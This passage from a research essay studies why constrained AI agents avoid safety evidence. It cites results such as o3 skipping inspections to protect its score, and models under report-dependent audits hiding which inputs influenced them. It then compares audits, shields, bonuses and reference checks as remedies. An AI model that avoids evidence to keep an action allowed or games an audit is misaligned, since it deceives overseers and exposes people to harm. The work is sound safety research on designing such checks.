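By this calculation, skipping evidence about minor issues protected o3's score, but skipping evidence about serious ones was a mistake. Separate inspection rates for minor and serious issues would show how often o3 did each.

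Two other results support the idea that o3 avoided information. In the main benchmark, it halted in 88 per cent of the inspected cases that called for halting, so an unfavourable finding usually did stop the launch. When Tafveez removed the duty from 25 scenarios that o3 had skipped, o3 inspected in 64 per cent of them. The same change affected 8 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's cases and none of GPT-5.5's. Tafveez also treats o3 as an exception.

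The experiment does not completely separate duty from payoff. Every prompt states that a delayed launch earns 0 points, and fixing a medium-severity issue takes two to three weeks. A duty to fix the issue therefore threatens the payoff even if the prompt leaves out the warning.

The absence of strategic ignorance from the models' stated reasons is weaker evidence than it seems. Except in the extreme condition, models in the main benchmark could use findings as they liked, so they had little reason to prefer ignorance. The classifier also counted a reason as strategic ignorance only if the model presented not knowing as useful, and, as Tafveez acknowledges, models may leave out what influenced them. For instance, describing scattered records as a possible report changed 48 to 80 per cent of selected decisions to skip, but only 20 to 68 per cent of the explanations mentioned it.

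SAFE also makes the decision unusually explicit. The model reads the payoffs and the offer of evidence in a single prompt, whereas a working agent may have to notice that something is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when they should not act, suggests that this is difficult. Across 17 models, missing information was about 1.5 times as hard to detect as a missing tool.

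### Neglect without a motive

Agents also ignore information that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks for software and everyday digital tasks. Depending on the task, the solution was in a file in the agent's working directory or available through a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution. The researchers recorded whether agents came across the solution and whether they then opened or used it.

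| Benchmark | Runs in which agents came across the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | more than 90% | less than 7% |

The open model gpt-oss-120b came across the documentation in 97.5 per cent of its AppWorld runs and called the command in 0.5 per cent.

The agents may have left the solutions unused because they suspected a trap or thought that using them would be cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' reasoning in cases where they saw a solution but didn't use it. It found no cases of suspicion, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 5 per cent. In most cases the reasoning never mentioned the solution. Other results also point to inattention. When the researchers prompted gpt-oss-120b to reflect on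 what it had just seen, its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 37 to 53 per cent. Giving the file a more explicit name made almost no difference.

These agents did worse by ignoring the information, so they had no motive to avoid it. An agent that leaves a safety report unread may also be ignoring it without a motive to avoid it. The experiments used a few open models, mostly from 2025, and stronger models may notice more.

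Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (November 2026) found similar neglect of safety information in *SEAM*, a test that gives agents ordinary office tasks that would harm someone if the agent failed to connect two facts. In one task, the agent has to book a session in a 40 °C hot tub for a pregnant client who should avoid water above 38 °C. In a quarter of the scenarios, the fact about the person is in a separate email that the agent does not need to open to complete the task.

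DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened that email when it ran without extended reasoning, and opened it in 6 per cent of runs with reasoning. It stopped before doing harm in eight of the nine runs in which it opened the email. A later version of the model, with reasoning, opened the email in 48 per cent of runs. This version did harm in 14 per cent of the runs in which it opened the email and in 88 per cent of the runs in which it did not. The agents had no sign that the email mattered and no score to protect by leaving it closed, so this was a failure to search widely enough.

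Zhou and colleagues also checked whether agents neglected safety more than other matters. In some tasks they replaced the safety limit with a budget or entitlement limit, such as a maximum price for a tour, and showed it on a page that the agent had to visit. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke these limits in 100 per cent of runs and the original safety limits in 82 per cent. With reasoning, the figures were 93 and 53 per cent. If the agent had been trying to avoid learning about harm, it should have neglected the safety limits more than the others.

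### Models that pay to look

Other experiments measured what models will give up for information. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which each agent has a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and it must pay a fee and give up a reward of its own to do so.

In a controlled version, the partner's behaviour was fixed so that looking always led to success for the team. Looking was then worth the fee, $k$, only if the agent's share of the team's reward exceeded $0.35 + k$. Near this threshold, two models' decisions depended almost entirely on whether looking was worth the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below the threshold and always looked when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model, looked in none of 405 decisions just below it and in 404 of 405 just above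 it.

In the controlled version of the game, some models looked for safety evidence even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Claude Fable 5 looked in 98 per cent of these decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 per cent, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes accepted the loss to keep the other agent from an unsafe choice. But the controlled version was a poor guide to Fable 5's behaviour in the full game, where both agents made their own decisions. There it looked in 56 per cent of cases when looking was free and in only 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15.

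Malenfant's game tests whether a model will give something up to protect someone else. It does not test whether the model avoids information, because nothing the agent discovers restricts its own choices.

Models can also seek too much information. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models answer questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point. The largest deduction for consulting was at least 1.5 points, so even a correct expert answer scored lower than the model's own wrong answer. At that deduction, the models still consulted the expert in 21 to 94 per cent of cases. Introducing a deduction of 0.1 points made four of the models consult the expert more often than they did with no deduction.

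Difficulty with the calculation may explain part of this. In a separate numerical task by You and colleagues, the models chose the option with the higher expected score in 59 to 69 per cent of trials when the prompt gave the probabilities and costs, and in 83 to 99.7 per cent when it gave both expected scores. The models in SAFE were larger, but they also had to calculate expected scores themselves. A model can therefore choose differently from a score maximiser because of poor arithmetic as well as a preference for or against looking.

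### People who prefer not to know

In the experiments that inspired SAFE, people divide money and can choose not to see the other person's payoff. These experiments go back to a 2007 study by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, who wrote of "moral wiggle room" because not knowing gives people an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair.

*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Of the participants given the choice, 40 per cent declined to learn the consequences of their actions. Participants were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the experimenters told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

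In the SAFE condition closest to the human experiments, with free evidence and no duty, none of the models declined to look. But a SAFE model loses 150 points if the launch fails, so the evidence helps it protect its own score, whereas the hidden information in the human experiments concerns only someone else's payoff. A person who would take the larger sum anyway gains nothing from learning it, and learning it may force them to give up either the money or their good opinion of themselves.

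In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) plans to give a language model the same choice that people face in these experiments. In a comparison condition, all the money goes to the model, so revealing the payoffs has no moral significance. Hua will count the behaviour as moral wiggle room only if the model reveals the payoffs less often when another person is affected, and makes more selfish choices when the payoffs are hidden than when they are shown. Both differences must be at least 10 percentage points.

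Hua predicts that neither will appear, because a language model has no self-image to protect. The theory of constrained agents leads to the same prediction when the prompt tells the model to maximise its own payoff, since knowing the other person's payoff would not limit its choices. In another version, the prompt tells the model to follow widely accepted norms of fairness even at the expense of its payoff. The model would then have to give up money if it learned that the two payoffs conflicted, which is closer to the rule that o3 faced. In April 2026, the trial registry listed Hua's study as in development, with an end date of 31 December.

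## Constraint designs that remove the incentive, and what they cost

A designer can choose a constraint that never gives an agent a reason to avoid evidence, or keep one that sometimes does and add a mechanism that makes the agent examine the evidence. Many constraints are hard rules, which allow an action under some beliefs and forbid it under others. A belief threshold is a hard rule, and so is a limit reapplied after every observation if the agent makes only a single decision. A short test identifies which hard rules never give the agent a reason to avoid evidence.

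### A test for hard rules

Call a state possible if the agent gives it a probability above zero. Call a rule immune if no signal, however someone designs it, can take away an action that the agent may take now. A hard rule is immune exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are.
- Ruling out a state never removes permission to act.

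The proof starts from what signals can do to a belief. Let $b$ be the agent's current belief, and let $b'$ be any belief whose possible states are all possible under $b$. Some signal then leads from $b$ to $b'$. To build it, let $k$ be the smallest value of $b(s)/b'(s)$ among the states that are possible under $b'$. This makes $k\,b'(s)$ at most $b(s)$ in every state, so $k$ is above 0 and at most 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula for a signal then gives a sensor that sounds an alarm in state $s$ with probability

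$$z(s) = \frac{k\,b'(s)}{b(s)}.$$

The alarm sounds with overall probability $k$ and leaves the agent with the belief $b'$.

No signal can raise the probability of a state from zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies each state's old probability. The beliefs an agent might reach by observing are therefore exactly those that give positive probability only to states it already considers possible.

An immune rule has to meet both conditions. If two beliefs have the same possible states, a signal can lead from either to the other, so the rule has to allow the same actions under both. A signal can also lead from one belief to any other that has only some of its possible states, so the rule has to keep every permission when the set of possible states shrinks. A rule that meets both conditions still allows, after any observation, everything it allowed before. The agent can therefore ignore what it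 observes, and the short proof for expected-cost constraints applies.

If a rule is not immune, some reward function makes the agent avoid information. For example, if the action that the alarm would forbid has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0, the agent gets 1 without the sensor and at most $1-k$ with it.

The rule "never act if harm is possible" passes the test. The rule "never act if harm is certain" also depends only on which states are possible, but it fails because ruling out the safe states removes permission to act. A robot that must stay off ground it knows is dangerous follows this second kind of rule.

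Every probability threshold strictly between 0 and 1 also leaves the incentive in place. Suppose the cave rover puts the probability of rocks in tunnel A at 0.01 and may enter A if that probability is at most 0.5. A sensor sounds an alarm in every rocky tunnel and in about 0.7 per cent of clear ones, so an alarm would raise the probability to 0.6. The rover would lose access to A on 1.7 per cent of trips, so it does slightly better with the sensor off. Tightening the threshold changes which beliefs and sensors cause the problem, but doesn't remove it unless the threshold is zero.

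An expected-cost constraint set once also removes the incentive to avoid information, but for a different reason: it does not make permission to act depend on the agent's current belief. When the limit is zero, an expected-cost limit, a belief threshold and a per-observation limit all forbid the agent to act if harm is possible.

The same reasoning covers tasks with many steps. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies agents that must reach a goal without any chance of entering a bad state. It proves that whether a safe plan exists depends only on the set of states the agent might be in, and that if one exists for a given set, one exists for every subset of it. An agent under this rule that has a safe plan will therefore still have one after learning more.

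### The price of forbidding every possible harm

In the two-tunnel example, the worst-case rule gives up much of the reward. A "clear" reading from the 80 per cent sensor still leaves rocks possible, so the rover always takes tunnel B, earns 4 and does no damage. A perfect sensor would let it earn 7, also with no damage. The rover has no reason to avoid the imperfect sensor or to use it.

Engineers enforce such rules with a shield, a filter that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on learning agents in six simulated environments. One type of agent never broke the safety rule with a shield, but without one it broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and kept breaking it after training. Most of the agents also learned faster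 with a shield, because they wasted fewer episodes on crashes.

In one of these environments, a worst-case rule also encourages the agent to look. The agent has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot, which it can see only at close range. At one point the shield blocks two of the agent's moves because the robot might be nearby. The agent then scans the whole grid, which narrows down where the robot could be.

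A shield of this kind requires a model of which events are possible, but not of their probabilities. An agent therefore gains nothing from a convenient estimate of how often its sensor is wrong. However, the guarantee fails if the designer's model omits a possible event.

The rule works badly when sensors are unreliable. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tried a worst-case shield in four environments where the agent could misread its situation:

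| Environment | States | Distinct observations | Result with the worst-case shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 16 | 16 | No safe plan exists, so the shield blocks almost every run at the start |
| Grid with obstacles | 50 | 3 | The agent gets stuck in 98–99% of runs |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | About 97–99% of runs finish safely and none get stuck |
| Grid with limited fuel | 344 | 29 | The shield is too large to compute |

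The rule had almost no downside where an observation nearly identified the state. Elsewhere the agent could seldom rule out any state, and the shield gave a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 the same weight as one with a probability of 49 per cent.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested shields that use a belief threshold. In the grid with obstacles, the agent with the simplest of these shields got stuck in 52 per cent of runs and crashed in 16 per cent. In the taxiing task, the agent got stuck in 15.5 per cent of runs and failed in 35.5 per cent. A threshold therefore lets the agent get more done, but it also leads to more harm and gives the agent an incentive to avoid information. The experiments measured only the first two effects, because none of the agents could refuse an observation.

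Relaxing the worst-case rule to treat very improbable states as impossible makes it fail the test, because any probability cut-off above zero turns it back into a threshold.

Computing a worst-case shield is also hard, because the number of sets of possible states doubles with every state added, reaching about $10^{15}$ for fifty states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large problem into parts, such as the quarters of a map, and computes a smaller shield for each. This method handles environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

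### Remedies that keep the original limit

Forbidding every possible harm is impractical for most designers. Suppose they keep the per-observation limit of 5. The rover then leaves its sensor off, earning 10 and doing damage of 5, because this earns it 3 more than using the sensor. Each of four remedies can get the rover to use the sensor, earn 7 from the tunnels and do damage of 1, but each requires something different from the designer.

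| Remedy | What the designer needs | Problem that remains | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory check | A way to block the action until the agent has looked | The agent still gains if the check fails | Tested on a language-model agent |
| Random audits | Audits that the agent cannot influence | Rare audits need large penalties | Tested on language models in a related task |
| Bonus for looking | An estimate of what the agent loses by looking | The agent makes useless observations | Derived only |
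| Reference check | A defined check that someone can run afterwards | The agent may avoid anything beyond that check | Derived only |

### Compulsory checks

The most direct remedy is to block tunnel A until the rover has taken a reading. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested a rule like this on a language-model agent that handles customers' requests at a simulated bank. The agent is supposed to verify a customer's identity before changing any records. When nothing enforced this order, it changed records too early in 4.3 per cent of tasks.

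One of their designs used a program that guessed which stage the conversation had reached and allowed only the actions suited to that stage. This did not help. The agent made early changes in 4.4 per cent of tasks, and its success rate fell from 46 to 20 per cent. An early change could get through whenever the program guessed the wrong stage.

The other design blocked every change, at any stage, until the identity check had succeeded. None of the agent's 467 changes came too early, and it completed 49 per cent of its tasks, about the same share as before. The average cost of a task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations became longer.

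Written instructions were less reliable than the block. With another model, Haiku 4.5, early changes occurred in 41.7 per cent of tasks without the instructions and 15.6 per cent with them. The model also completed fewer tasks when given the instructions.

The bank agent had no evident reason to avoid information, so the test does not show how well a compulsory check would work against an agent that benefits from defeating it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes checking every action before it takes effect, acknowledges that its method is meant for agents that make mistakes, not ones that game the check. The method's main drawback is that it sometimes refuses a valid action, which the agent can then repair or retry.

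Requiring the rover to take a reading does not remove its incentive to avoid information. If the sensor gave random readings, the rover could comply with the rule, keep its belief at 0.5, enter A every time and earn 10. So the designer has to make sure the sensor works, for example by testing it on a tunnel known to have rocks.

In this example, an expected-cost limit of 1, set once, leads to the same reward and damage without forcing the rover to use its sensor, because the rover then gains by using it. The drawback is that in other situations the agent may go on after seeing danger, which is why Ho and colleagues reapplied the limit.

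### Audits that the agent cannot influence

If the designer cannot block the action, they can require a reading and audit some of the trips. The rover gains 3 by skipping the reading, so the average penalty for skipping it has to exceed 3. If auditors examine one trip in ten, the penalty for each violation they find must be more than 30.

Auditors usually prefer to look where there are signs of trouble. But auditing only the trips on which the sensor gave an alarm strengthens a rover's incentive to keep its sensor off, because a rover that does so will never be audited.

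Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in a related setting in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A language model answers a question and reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor can check a part by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changes, but can check only some of the parts. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and the result of the check.

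Even an honest model loses points when the auditor checks it, because a few trials give only a rough estimate. If changing a part would alter the answer half the time, an honest report loses an average of $0.5 \times 0.5/3 \approx 0.08$ points in a check with three trials. Suppose the auditor has $k$ checks to share out and gives more of them to the parts that the model calls important. If $p_j$ is the importance that the model reports for part $j$, the expected number of checks on that part is

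$$k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}.$$

A model that reports zero for a part avoids any check on it.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for an ideal agent in 4,000 cases. With checks allocated in this way, the agent falsely reported that 36.9 per cent of the parts had no influence. When the checks did not depend on the report, it always told the truth. Spreading 10 per cent of the checks evenly, whatever the report, made about 98 per cent of its reports truthful without increasing the total number of checks.

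They also gave five language models a choice between truthful and distorted reports. When the prompt listed the expected score for each report, the models nearly always hid the influences under the first rule and told the truth when checks did not depend on the report. When the prompt only described the rules, they chose the truthful report much less often. The models could follow the incentive but did not reliably work it out. The experiment concerned explanations of answers, so it is indirect evidence about agents that avoid safety information.

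The 10 per cent share was enough because the ideal agent had so little to gain by hiding, but the rover has much more to gain. Suppose auditors can examine 10 of every 100 trips and choose nine because of alarms and one at random. A rover that never looks then has a 1 per cent chance of an audit on each trip, so the penalty has to exceed 300.

Random selection also helps when agents can learn to recognise the signs of an audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those that follow a warning, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

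### Bonuses for looking

The designer could also reward the rover for turning its sensor on. With a bonus of 3.1, the rover gets $7 + 3.1 = 10.1$ with the sensor on and 10 with it off, so it uses the sensor. A bonus below 3 would not change its choice.

The bonus must be larger when the agent has more to gain from a dangerous action. If tunnel A were worth 100 instead of 10, the rover would lose 48 by looking, and a bonus of 3.1 would be far too small.

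A large enough bonus can also distort the agent's behavior. If the rover gets 3.1 for every reading, four readings earn it 12.4, more than it can earn by driving through either tunnel. It would also collect the bonus when it is almost certain that A is clear and the reading could not change its decision. If any sensor qualifies, the rover does best with one that gives random readings, because it then keeps access to A and gets 13.1 in total. The designer therefore has to specify which sensor qualifies and give the bonus only once.

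A designer can compensate the agent for bad news without predicting how often it will come. Suppose the rover gets a bonus of 6 after each "rocky" reading, which is what it loses by taking B instead of A. It then gets a total of 10 after either reading, so it has no reason to avoid any sensor, whatever its accuracy. But a rover that already knows A is rocky would now take a reading just to collect the bonus. With a bonus above 6, the rover would also prefer false alarms to accurate readings.

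These figures come from the example, not from tests on AI agents. The closest results suggest caution about bonuses. When Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for each part that the model reported and the auditor checked, the ideal agent stopped hiding influences and started inventing them, reporting an importance of about 0.39 for parts that had none. Some language models also consult an expert when doing so is certain to lower their score, as You and colleagues found, so a bonus could worsen a tendency to seek too much information.

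Removing the charge for looking at evidence is simpler than adding a bonus, and it was enough for most of the models Tafveez tested. But it does not compensate an agent for losing an action that the evidence might rule out, which may be why o3 often declined even free evidence.

### What a reasonable check would have shown

The designer can also judge the agent by evidence it could have obtained. Suppose an inspector takes a reading at tunnel A with a standard 80 per cent sensor on every trip, whether or not the rover looks. The rule forbids the rover from entering A if that reading is "rocky".

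A rover that cannot see the reading must take B every time to be sure of obeying the rule, and it earns 4. If it sees the reading, it can take A after "clear" and earn 7. Seeing the reading is now worth 3 to the rover, compared with $-3$ under the original rule. Whether a trip breaks the rule depends on the tunnel, the inspector's reading and the rover's choice, but not on what the rover knows. A rover that sees the reading can therefore ignore it and comply just as it would have without seeing it, so the short proof applies again.

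This remedy removes the incentive to avoid information even if the designer sets the wrong penalty. Suppose the rover receives a penalty for each forbidden trip. If the penalty is less than 6, the rover enters A after either reading, so the reading has no value to it. If the penalty is more than 6, the reading has positive value. A small penalty may still fail to prevent damage.

The designer must define the reference check in advance, and its quality determines how much harm the agent may do. With a 60 per cent sensor as the standard, a rover that follows the readings still earns 7, but its expected damage rises from 1 to 2. With a perfect sensor, the damage falls to 0. Someone must also be able to obtain the reading if the agent has not. For a software agent, this could mean running a skipped test on a saved copy of the program, but some evidence disappears before anyone can examine it.

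In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, which it bought overseas without US patent markings, and then asked a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. Under the Court's test, a defendant is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected a weaker standard that required only indifference to a known risk.

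That test would miss many constrained agents. For example, under a belief threshold of 0.5, a rover that puts the probability of rocks at 0.4 gains by leaving its sensor off. The test would miss this rover because 0.4 is not a high probability, and never switching a sensor on may not count as a deliberate step.

The law of constructive knowledge goes further, because it also covers what someone should have known. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew about or should have known about in the circumstances. Civilian superiors can be responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A commander therefore gains less than a civilian superior by not asking for reports. The treaty does not specify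 which checks a commander should make, so judges decide that afterwards, but an agent that plans ahead needs to know the standard before it acts.

A rule that covers both what an agent knew and what it should have known still leaves some incentive to avoid information. Suppose the reference reading is "clear", so the rover may take A and earn 10. A perfect second inspection would find rocks 20 per cent of the time and force the rover to take B, which would lower its expected reward to 8.8. The rover would give up as much as 1.2 of reward to avoid that inspection, even though the inspection would cut expected damage from 2 to 0. The designer can remove this incentive by counting only the reference reading, but the rover may then drive over rocks it has seen.
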